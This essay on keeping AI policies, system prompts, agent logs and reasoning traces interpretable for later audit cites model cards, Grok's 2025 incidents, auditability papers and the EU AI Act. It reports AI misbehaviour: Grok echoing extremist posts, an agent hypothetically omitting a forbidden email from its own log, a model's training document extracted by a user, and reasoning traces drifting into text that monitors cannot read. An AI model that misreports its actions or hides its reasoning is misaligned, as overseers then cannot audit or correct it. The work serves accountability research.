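The comparisons with human experts also changed. On a test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI called a score of 54% the "consensus expert baseline" in February and the 80th-percentile expert's performance in September. Its virology test went from 350 questions to 322. OpenAI warns in the Astra card against comparing its results directly with those in older cards, but someone who sees the figures in a table elsewhere can easily miss the warning.

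It also edited the Astra card after publication. Six days after the release, it renamed and revised a section on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. It later corrected some health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. A dated change log at the top lists these edits, which is good practice, but a reviewer with an undated quotation would still have to work out which version it came from.

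### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed what it meant by an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it used these numbered levels, adapted from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, to describe models. An ASL-3 model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities. In version 2.0, from October 2024, "ASL-3" became the name of a standard of protection, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed it.

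In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule that out. A reader who had only the 2023 policy would take "Claude Opus 4, ASL-3" to describe the model's capabilities. The later policy would correct this by showing that the label refers to safeguards, but the reader would still need Anthropic's announcement to learn that they were a precaution.

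Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, from February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A reviewer who finds that Anthropic kept training a model without them may need to know the month to tell whether it broke its own policy.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards also use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Earlier cards used CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, whose names also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A reader who took all the numbers as one scale would rank CB-1 below CBRN-3, although both concern roughly the same thing, serious help for people with basic technical training.

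In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. These statements are compatible if CB-2 requires more than significant help, so a reviewer who had only the label "CB-2", and not its exact wording, could not tell whether Anthropic had contradicted itself.

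### One reply under two constitutions

Both companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, has revised it several times, and keeps dated versions online. In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI linked to the dated address of the 12 February 2025 version, so a reader can tell which text the company meant. OpenAI mentions its rules for teenagers in the Astra card. A reader who looked for them in the February version would miss the section on users under 18, which OpenAI added in December 2025.

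Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. The version it published in May 2023 was a list of short principles, drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and another laboratory's rules for a chatbot. The January 2026 version is a long essay that gives reasons for most of its guidance.

Medical advice is one area where the rules changed. Under one of the 2023 principles, the better reply was the one that "does not offer medical advice", though it could discuss medicine in general terms. In 2026 Anthropic wanted advice to be frank, tailored to the person's situation and "based in real care rather than defensive caution".

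Suppose a user writes that a rash has spread across their chest since their second dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and asks what to do. The model replies:

> This could be an allergic reaction. Don't take the next dose, and phone your doctor or pharmacist today to ask about a different antibiotic. If your face swells or you have trouble breathing, call an ambulance.

This is medical advice about one person's treatment, so it fails the 2023 principle, but it fits the 2026 passage well. A reply that only recommended seeing a professional would have done better under the 2023 principle but would look like defensive caution under the 2026 passage.

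The word "fails" could mislead here, because the documents had different purposes. In 2023 Anthropic used its principles during training, when a model compared two possible replies and chose the one that better fitted a given principle. Under this principle, the model would choose a more cautious reply over the amoxicillin advice, but it might choose the advice under a principle that favoured helpfulness. A reviewer who marked the advice as a breach would be misreading the list as a code of conduct.

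### What the public can still find

The main policies have survived well so far. Both versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are online, and AGORA, a research collection of AI rules, holds a copy of the superseded 2023 version. Anthropic keeps old versions of its scaling policy and a summary of the changes.

Some outsiders also keep copies of web pages. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracking site, stores dated versions of OpenAI's safety page with a hash for each. Its copies from June and August 2026 show that OpenAI stopped featuring the April 2025 framework on that page and featured newer posts instead. The framework was still in use, but someone who read only the page might have thought it had been dropped.

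OpenAI compiles a report on each important model's capabilities for its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends what to do about them, but publishes only part of what it learns. It also keeps some test questions secret, which is reasonable because a model could learn published answers in training. As a result, a later reader can see the score but cannot check what the questions were.

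In late 2025, between the publication of Anthropic's two constitutions, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own character and values. Amanda Askell, who leads that work at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document the company had used in training. So neither published constitution was a complete guide to a model from 2025, and the public learned of this document only because Weiss extracted the text.

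### Grok in May and July 2025

The instructions sent to a model with a particular request can matter more than the company's general policies for it, and they are harder to find afterwards. Two incidents with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how much a conversation can leave out.

On 14 May 2025, people on the social network X who asked Grok about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's pay, received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim about the killing of white farmers. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok's bot on X early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised to prevent employees from changing the prompts without review and to have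 staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not publish the added line or name the person who wrote it.

Grok had told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real, which was apparently close to the truth. But language models can produce plausible, unfounded explanations of their own behaviour, so a reader who had only the conversations could not have relied on Grok's explanation. The obvious guess would have been that training had made Grok keep returning to the claim.

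In early July xAI added a line to the published prompt encouraging Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Journalists pointed to the new line, and xAI removed it.

On 12 July, however, xAI blamed different lines. It said an update to code upstream of the bot had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread instead of refusing to. The company removed the old code, apologised and published the new system prompt.

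A reader's explanation of the July posts would depend on what else they had kept:

| Records available | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The conversations | Grok had learned these views in training |
| The conversations and the prompt on GitHub | The line about politically incorrect claims caused the posts |
| Both of these and xAI's statement | Old instructions made Grok copy extremist users |

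If xAI's account is right, reading the published prompt could therefore have made someone more confident in the wrong explanation. But the account deserves some caution, because xAI had a commercial reason to blame a few lines of text, which it could delete in minutes, instead of the model it was selling. Instructions to match the tone of a thread also don't fully explain why the model went as far as it did. An outsider could test xAI's account by giving the same version of the model the same posts with and without the old lines, but would need access to that version and the complete text that reached Grok.

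### Why the same request can get two answers

Context can be missing from a log even when there was no error or secret change. With Astra, OpenAI applies a stricter limit to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and the model refuses a broader range of security questions from them. Two people can therefore send the same question on the same day, and one gets help while the other is refused. Someone who compared the two conversations later might conclude that the model was erratic or biased, because neither conversation shows the risk assessment that led to the different responses.

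According to OpenAI, Astra declines romantic roleplay with users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. If the prediction is wrong, an adult gets a refusal meant for a teenager, and the conversation alone may not show why. OpenAI has also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. A reviewer who reads only one of them might not understand why the model responded so cautiously to a remark that seemed innocent.

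Even professional testers can lack the necessary context. When the UK AI Security Institute examined Astra's reasoning, it found more unclear phrases than in that of earlier models. It expected some to make sense to a reader who knew, for example, the classification levels in a "cyber model spec".

### Why companies keep instructions private

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI has published Grok's since the first incident. Many other instructions remain private, particularly those that businesses write for products built on another company's model.

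Companies keep some instructions private partly for security. If a company publishes the exact rule it uses to spot requests for malicious code, an attacker can word a request to avoid it. Telling people that their accounts are under suspicion would also help some of them avoid detection. Another reason is competition, since a business may have spent months refining a prompt that a rival could copy in seconds. Prompts can also contain customers' personal details or the terms of a contract. OpenAI's framework allows the company to protect safety or intellectual property by redacting or summarising what it publishes.

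These are decent reasons for not publishing an instruction today, but they don't justify failing to keep a copy. They also weaken with time, because a 2026 rule for spotting malicious code will be of little use to an attacker in 2041.

### Sealed deposit

A company could instead deposit its instructions with an independent keeper, who would store them unread until an agreed date or until a court or regulator asked for them. Software companies already do something similar with source code. They leave it with a third party, who releases it to a customer if the company goes bankrupt. For AI instructions, a deposit might work like this:

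1. The company's software collects everything that the model receives besides the user's own words, including the system prompt, descriptions of tools and any account settings that affect the answer.
2. It adds a long random number and computes a hash of the whole.
3. The company gives the text and the number to the keeper, and publishes the hash with the date.
4. When the keeper opens the deposit, anyone who receives the text and number can check them against the published hash.

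Without the random number, a person who suspected a short instruction could try to guess it by hashing a few thousand likely wordings and checking whether one matched.

Storing this much text would cost little. But keeping individual users' settings raises the same privacy problem that arose with old police files, so the keeper would need fixed dates for destroying those settings.

The July incident shows why the deposit should contain the text that actually reached the model. If xAI had deposited only the prompt file it meant to use, the deposit might have left out the lines that xAI later blamed. The software should therefore copy the text at the last step before the model receives it, and each log entry should include that copy's hash.

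A dishonest company could still deposit one text and use another. An auditor could catch some of this by arriving unannounced, sending test requests and comparing the hashes in the log with the deposit. The keeper could also attract thieves, because it would hold the private instructions of many competing firms. Splitting each deposit between two keepers, so that neither could read it alone, would reduce that risk but make the text easier to lose.

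It is harder to decide who may open a deposit early. Requiring the company's consent would make the keeper of little use to people like the subpostmasters, who needed records from organisations with strong reasons to withhold them. But if anyone with a complaint can demand the text, companies will say it is no longer sealed. A sensible compromise would let a court or ombudsman read the relevant instruction privately and tell both sides what it required in that case.

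For the imaginary benefits agency, a deposit could show what "skipped, per standing instruction" meant if the instruction was in the text sent to `elig-4`. It would not help if a manager had emailed the contractor to ask for the human check to be switched off in another program, because the model would never have received that email. The agency would have to deposit the email separately, and someone would have to realise at the time that it was an instruction.

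## Recording the policy in force with each agent decision

A reviewer who has every old version of an organisation's rules must still find out which version applied to a particular decision. The software that makes the decision can record this at the time, when it is easy to find. Two papers by overlapping teams set out what an AI agent's log must contain before anyone can check the agent's actions against a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers single actions, such as sending one email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the method to claims about many actions, such as a firm's statement that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders.

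### Five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues begin with the verdict an auditor should be able to reach, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. An auditor can fill in each part only if the log has a matching property, which the paper calls a dimension of auditability.

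| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It contains a database query but not the search terms or the result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It contains an email but not the earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for the approval that the policy requires |
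| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that called a service but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

A log can fail on one dimension and do well on the others. For example, an agency could sign every entry and still leave out the approvals.

Nian and colleagues considered interpretability as a sixth dimension but decided that action recoverability largely covers it, because that already measures how many of the fields needed to reconstruct an action survive. That seems too optimistic if the log is read in 2050. The imaginary benefits agency recorded its `lantern` result, `04`, in full, but the reviewer can't interpret it without the code list. People who use the codes every day are unlikely to count that list as one of the needed fields.

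### Comply, violate or undecidable

The paper deals only with structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "Tool X requires prior user approval". Checking such a policy against a log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable. "Undecidable" means that the log doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the agent complied.

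Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field is enough to cause this. Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and let R be the set of fields that survive in the records of the relevant steps. Suppose some required field f, such as the approver's name, is missing from all of those records.

1. An auditor can decide the policy only if R contains every field in F, or F ⊆ R.
2. The field f is in F but not in R.
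3. F is therefore not a subset of R, and the policy is undecidable.

The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result, but in practice it means that a log with no approval field is useless for checking approvals, whether it has ten entries or ten million. The old police files that did not record consent had the same defect.

The proof depends on what counts as a required field. Suppose a policy requires a manager's approval and also forbids payments at night. A payment at 3 a.m. violates the policy even if no approver was logged, but the proposition, taken literally, would make this case undecidable. An auditor can avoid the problem by checking each condition separately. The action violated the policy if it broke any condition, and complied if it met them all. If some conditions can't be checked and none is known to be broken, the result is undecidable.

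An empty field can also be ambiguous. If a log has no entry for a retry, the agent may not have retried, or the software may not record retries. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity. The benefits agency could similarly write "retries: 0" when the agent doesn't retry.

### How strong the evidence is

The most encouraging measurements come from Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It checks each call against the organisation's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed record of each call and chains the records by hash, so that changing one breaks the links after it. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and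 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a fast response.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports a much shorter time, a few microseconds, for the policy decision alone. The Aegis time includes sending the call to a separate service and back. Both times come from the developers' own tests, but speed is unlikely to be a serious obstacle.

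These tests don't show that an outsider could later reach the right verdict from the records. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they developed, and that they never fully audited a deployed system. The 8.3 milliseconds also covers only what software can collect. People still have to write down what a rule means and why they adopted it.

The evidence that existing logs are inadequate is less direct. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues treat these findings as a sign that the projects would also fail an audit. That is plausible, but security flaws don't establish that a project's logs are missing fields.

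In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined accountability in 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described how someone could challenge an action. They chose sources rich in technical detail and could not see private controls, so these counts are not an estimate of how most companies behave. They also note that a trace can list every tool call but omit the version of the policy that allowed it.

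Later analysis can recover little of this information. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in an agent's text so that an auditor can work out which of several agents wrote each part. After they removed all the agents' names, the method's attribution score was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. But analysis cannot recover a required field that left no trace anywhere.

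### Five findings about a firm's emails

Zhao explains the method with an example invented for teaching. A firm's agent can read a folder of documents, summarise them and email them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this yet, because the statement doesn't specify a period or define approval.

To make a claim auditable, the firm must specify four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with policy P-7, version 3. Under that version, each such email needs a grant, which is a signed permission from the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's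 hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. The whole claim is "contradicted" if these records establish even one violation. It is "supported" only if the auditor has evidence that the records include every relevant email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

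- **Configuration only.** The agent's settings allow it to email any address and include an approval step. They don't show what it sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.
- **Email tx-19.** The server recorded that a user called Alvarez approved a grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later, and the recipient and attachment matched. This email complied.
- **Email tx-23.** The agent sent this one to a press address on 6 March. It logged a confirmation by Alvarez in its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant. The email violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March.
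- **Email tx-31.** The agent's entry mentions no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the result is undecidable.
- **A fourth email.** The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains three. A person might have used the account, so nobody can yet say whether the agent sent the fourth.

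The server issued no grant for tx-23, but Alvarez may well have wanted to send the email. The chat window recorded a confirmation, but of a kind that P-7 doesn't accept. A reviewer who had the log without the policy would probably think Alvarez had approved the email properly.

The fourth email shows why the auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao compares two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sent three permitted emails and logged them. In the other, it also sent a forbidden email and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both, so an auditor who has nothing else must reach the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the log would pass every check in either case.

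A preprint that Zhao cites tested this by planting 28 omissions and fabrications in logs. A hash chain over the agent software's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

Zhao's proofs assume that the independent systems record everything accurately and that the agent never logs an action it didn't take. The Horizon cases give reason to doubt both assumptions, because the Horizon software recorded a reversal under the name of a subpostmaster who had not made it. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real audits.

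### The same emails under a later version

Suppose the firm finds that people approve attachments without looking at them, and on 1 May 2026 it issues version 4 of P-7. This version keeps every requirement of version 3 and adds that the approver must open the attachment before approving the grant. None of the three systems records when someone opens a file.

| | Version 3, in force in March | Version 4, in force from May |
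|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Complies | Undecidable: no record of whether Alvarez opened the file |
| tx-23 | Violates: no grant | Violates: no grant |
| tx-31 | Undecidable: server log lost | Undecidable: server log lost, and no record of opening |
| Fourth email | Undecidable: sender unknown | Undecidable: sender unknown |
| Claim about all March emails | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The verdict on tx-19 changes from "complies" to "undecidable" even though its records are the same. The verdict on tx-23 doesn't change, because the missing grant violates both versions of the policy whether or not anyone opened the file.

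A reviewer could easily use the wrong column. Zhao's two sample log entries include the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time, but have no field for the policy version. Someone who found only version 4 in the firm's files would report that nobody could tell whether tx-19 was properly approved, even though the firm had met every requirement in force at the time. The reviewer can still ask whether a March email would satisfy the May policy, but should label the answer as a retrospective judgement.

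The firm might be able to fill the gap from its document system, since many such systems keep a list of who opened each file and when. If that list survived, the reviewer could decide whether tx-19 met version 4, though opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it.

### What to store with the refusal of February 2035

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a fuller record called a decision artifact. It includes the policy versions in force, the circumstances at the time, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting those not chosen. In Chernov's test, these records were enough to answer all six audit questions, while an ordinary log of permitted and refused requests was enough to answer two. Chernov both designed the record and chose the questions, so the score is best read as an illustration of what ordinary logs leave out.

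A decision artifact made for the benefits agency's refusal would need some further material for a reader in 2050.

| What the agency stores | What the reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The full text of the policy, and its hash | What rule 14(3)(b) required |
| The dates between which the policy was valid | Whether it applied on 11 February 2035, or on the date of the claim |
| The date when staff entered it into the system | Whether `elig-4` had the current rule |
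| The versions of the model and tools, with their code lists | Which model made the decision, and what `04` meant that day |
| The system prompt, as the model received it | What the agent had been told to do |
| Exceptions, with their author, scope and end date | Who allowed the skipped human check, and for which claims |
| Definitions of working terms | Whether "declined" was final |
| The reasons for the rule and for each exception | What the agency was trying to achieve |

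The dates of validity and entry can differ. Suppose a new version of the rule became law on 1 February but staff didn't load it until 14 February. The agent would have decided the claim on 11 February under the old version, which was no longer law. A reviewer who had only the dates of validity might think the agent had ignored the new rule, while one who had only the date of entry might think the old rule still applied. Database designers call a record with both kinds of date bitemporal. When staff find a mistake in it, they add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place.

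Exceptions are the easiest item to lose, because a manager may grant one in an email or a conversation. The agency could program its system to skip a human check only if the log entry points to a stored exception. The manager would have to write the exception down before it could take effect. The program that sends refusal letters could keep the second record that Zhao recommends by noting whether a staff member had approved each letter.

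The reasons for a rule help reviewers judge cases that its writers didn't foresee. If the agency suspended human checks to clear a backlog of simple claims, a reviewer could ask whether the claim under review was simple. Officials may write reasons that make themselves look good, but a reason recorded in 2035 is still better evidence than one reconstructed after a complaint.

The policy text alone may also not show how the software applied it. Chernov tested a prototype on rules for managing computer clusters, where the system permits a request unless a rule forbids it. Under the next set, written in Amazon's Cedar policy language, a request failed unless a rule permitted it. The prototype's original assumption that requests are permitted by default would have reversed every authorization policy in the second set. A later reader could make the same mistake, so the agency should record which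 software evaluated its rules and what it did when no rule matched.

### Why the agency must keep the text as well as the hash

The agency can store the text of its rulebook once and put the text's 32-byte hash in each entry. Readers can then use the hash to look up the text. For a 2-megabyte rulebook and a million entries, this takes about 34 megabytes altogether, whereas copying the rulebook into every entry would take 2 terabytes.

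This arrangement fails if the agency loses the text. Nobody can reconstruct a rule of several thousand characters from a 32-byte hash, which contains too little information. The reviewer can only find a possible copy elsewhere, hash it and see whether the result matches. Even a genuine copy may fail the test if, for example, a law library has reissued the rule with a new page header.

The agency should keep the exact policy file in several places, along with a plain-text copy readable without special software. A program could check monthly that each hash in the log still leads to a matching file. If the agency starts recording hashes only in 2040, they will show that the files haven't changed since then, but not that the agent used those files in 2035.

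### Decided examples for words like "proportionate"

A program can't check whether a refusal was proportionate in the way it can check whether a grant exists. Nian and colleagues leave rules of this kind as an open problem, giving the example of an instruction that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. Even rules written for computers can be hard to translate. Chernov could express only 28 of 49 published cluster-management policies in the prototype's rule language, and just three before extending it.

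Storing the agency's definition of "proportionate" would help, but the definition will probably contain other words that need judgement, such as "reasonable" or "serious". Decided examples show how staff applied them. Suppose the agency kept these two invented cases from January 2035:

- A single claimant asked for 30 a month and gave an address that did not match the register. Staff refused without a home visit and called this proportionate, since a visit would have cost more than a year's support.
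- A family facing eviction asked for 900 a month and had the same problem with their address. A supervisor overturned the refusal as disproportionate because nobody had phoned the landlord.

A reviewer could infer that staff weighed the cost of an enquiry against both the sum and the harm of a wrong refusal. If claim HS-2207731 came from a household of three with high rent, it would look more like the second case, and the agent's note, "Refusal is proportionate," would be doubtful by the agency's own standard.

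If staff pick only easy cases as examples, the boundary will be unclear, and if a manager picks only cases that went well, the office will look more careful than it was. The agency should include refusals that a supervisor or tribunal overturned. It should also keep examples from different years, because staff may have become stricter without changing the definition.

### What the EU AI Act requires

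The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

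Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention policy versions or system prompts. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, for which Article 12 lists a few compulsory fields. Providers of other systems must work out what to record from the purposes of logging, which are mainly safety and monitoring. A log could serve those purposes well and still not explain why a particular person was refused.

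These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For some of those products, the Commission may limit several duties, including those in Articles 12, 18 and 19, where other EU law gives equal protection. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date generally gets a grace period until its design changes significantly, but this wouldn't cover a system first sold in 2035.

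Three other articles set the retention periods. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same rule for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software guide, gives ten years for the logs of high-risk systems, apparently confusing them with these documents.

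Suppose a provider first markets the benefits system on 15 January 2035, and the agency uses it to refuse the claim on 11 February. The table shows when the Act would allow each item to be discarded if no other law applied.

| Material | Minimum period | Could be gone after |
|---|---|---|
| The log of the refusal | Six months | 11 August 2035 |
| Technical documentation | Ten years from marketing | 15 January 2045 |
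| Quality-management documents | Ten years from marketing | 15 January 2045 |
| Outside assessors' decisions and approved changes, if any | Ten years from marketing | 15 January 2045 |
| EU declaration of conformity | Ten years from marketing | 15 January 2045 |
| The agency's emailed exceptions and working definitions | None in these four articles | Any time |

Everything in the table could lawfully be deleted by 2050. The minimum retention period would have ended almost five years earlier for the technical documents and more than 14 years earlier for the log of the refusal. This holds for any launch date in 2035, since the last ten-year period would end in December 2045. If the agency were still using the system on 1 January 2050, these articles would require logs to be kept only from about July 2049.

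The ten years run from the system's launch, so the provider has to keep the documentation for less time after a later decision. If the agency used the same system to refuse a claim in December 2044, the provider could discard the technical documentation a month later. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documents available to national authorities, but that doesn't give the claimant a right to see them.

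Other laws may require longer retention, especially in finance and for public archives. The Act's periods are minimums, so an agency may keep records longer if it has a lawful reason. But a reviewer in 2050 can't assume that missing records indicate misconduct.

### Standards still in draft

Technical standards could specify more precisely what to record. The most relevant is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems. It reached its current final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, according to Zhao, who had not been able to read it. A European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, is also awaiting approval. Either might require logs to include the policy version, but neither Zhao's paper nor the published status of the drafts shows whether they do.

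The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two drafts on related subjects. NIST AI 300-1, from July 2026, provides templates for documenting datasets and models. It leaves complete systems to future work, so it has no standard field for an approval step or for the rules that decide whether an agent's action takes effect. NIST AI 200-2, from August, covers evaluation. Zhao has asked NIST to add documentation of the versions of tools used with a model, and to require evaluation records to name exactly what was tested.

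A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, goes further on agents' permissions by calling for versioned policies and tamper-evident audit records. But its seven compulsory audit fields include the action requested without details such as an email's recipient, so a log with only those fields could not show whether tx-19 complied with P-7. Organisations can add the missing details, and Zhao wants the draft to require them. The general aim has broad support. A report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

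### Fuller records and privacy

Fuller records bring back the privacy risk that the old police files posed, since a housing claim may include a family's income, health and reasons for leaving home. The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection law in force, and that law generally forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. It allows longer storage for archives in the public interest, with safeguards, but the possibility that a reviewer might want the records in 2050 is unlikely to justify keeping every claim. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and do not claim to have solved it.

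But much of the context needed to interpret a decision contains little or no personal data. The text of rule 14(3)(b), the meaning of `04` and the reason for suspending human checks are the same for every claimant. Staff would first need to remove personal details from the system prompts and decided examples. The agency could then keep this material permanently in a policy archive and store the claims separately, with fixed deletion dates. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving auditors, users and other affected people different views of the same action, so none of them has to see the full trace.

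The policy archive would also take fairly little work, since the amount depends mainly on how often the rules change. An agency that changes its rules and exceptions 20 times a year has to write 20 explanations, whether it decides a thousand claims or a million.

Deleting the claims makes it harder for someone to challenge an old refusal. The agency could enclose a signed copy of the log entry with each refusal letter, including the hashes of the policies that applied. It could then delete its own copy on schedule and keep only the policy archive and the public key needed to check the signature. In 2050 a claimant could bring the entry back, and a reviewer could look up the rules behind it. This would protect privacy better than keeping everyone's file, but people lose letters, and those facing eviction are probably more likely to lose them than most.

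## Reasoning traces read by someone other than the model that wrote them

The benefits agency could also store the text that `elig-4` wrote before it refused the claim. If this reasoning trace showed that the address database had not responded, the reviewer could work out what `04` meant without the code list. But `elig-4` wrote the trace to reach an answer, and perhaps nobody checked whether a person could follow it. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well outsiders can follow such traces, a property they call legibility. Their test readers are nearly always other language models, which are much cheaper than people.

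### How training can change a trace's wording

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, so at first it writes much as they do. To improve its reasoning, a developer then commonly uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR):

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes a trace and a final answer.
2. A program compares the final answer with the correct one. In the simplest version, it gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
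3. The training software adjusts the model so that whatever it wrote before a correct answer becomes more likely.

The program grades only the final answer, not the trace. If the question asks for the price of six pens at £2 each, "Six pens at £2 cost £12" and "pens six gate double 12" both score 1 as long as the model then answers 12. If the second wording turns up often in successful attempts, training will make it more common. Supervised fine-tuning instead teaches the model to reproduce worked solutions word by word, which pulls odd wording back towards the examples.

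Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how a model's traces move away from ordinary human language, which they call language drift. They prove that supervised training keeps this drift below a fixed limit, while RLVR permits any amount of it. (Semantic drift among people takes years, but a model's language can drift during training, before anyone has used it. A reviewer in 2050 may have to deal with both.)

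Drift won't necessarily happen just because it is possible. Other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to what the model already did. Sullivan and Koller therefore expect little drift when a model can nearly do the task before training, and more when it has to discover a new way of working. Developers may also add pressures that encourage drift. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, mentions penalties for long reasoning, which encourage a model to abbreviate.

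An early example of hard-to-read traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that switched between English and Chinese. Its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, which made the traces easier to read but lowered performance somewhat. Mixed English and Chinese is a milder problem for a later reader than text that belongs to no language, because it can be translated.

### Unreadable passages in 14 models

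Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 experiment in which Arun Jose looked for such text. Jose gave 14 models graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ and six of Anthropic's Claude models. An AI judge graded the traces for legibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote passages that the judge found illegible, then returned to ordinary prose for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek made R1 from, almost never did this, so the reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The passages were more common late in a trace and on harder questions. In one trace about a chemical reaction, R1 began in clear English and ended with "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot", followed by the answer, 2.

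Jose then tested whether QwQ used its illegible text by cutting each trace where it became illegible and making the model answer from what was left. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. This suggests that the illegible text was useful, but the cut also removed any legible text that came later and left the model less text in which to reason, so some of the extra errors may have had nothing to do with the odd wording.

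If the strange text were a more powerful way of thinking than plain language, traces with more of it should succeed more often. Jose sampled QwQ 100 times on each question and compared the legibility of each trace with whether its answer was right. The average correlation was 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Jose concluded that the illegible text probably helps the model but is no better than plain language. For example, a meaningless word might have come before a useful step during training, so the model learned to write the word whenever it was about to take that step.

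The cause matters to a later reader, who might be able to break a code the model had invented, given patience and enough samples. But if the words are only habits left over from training, any hidden meaning the reader finds in them is the reader's own invention.

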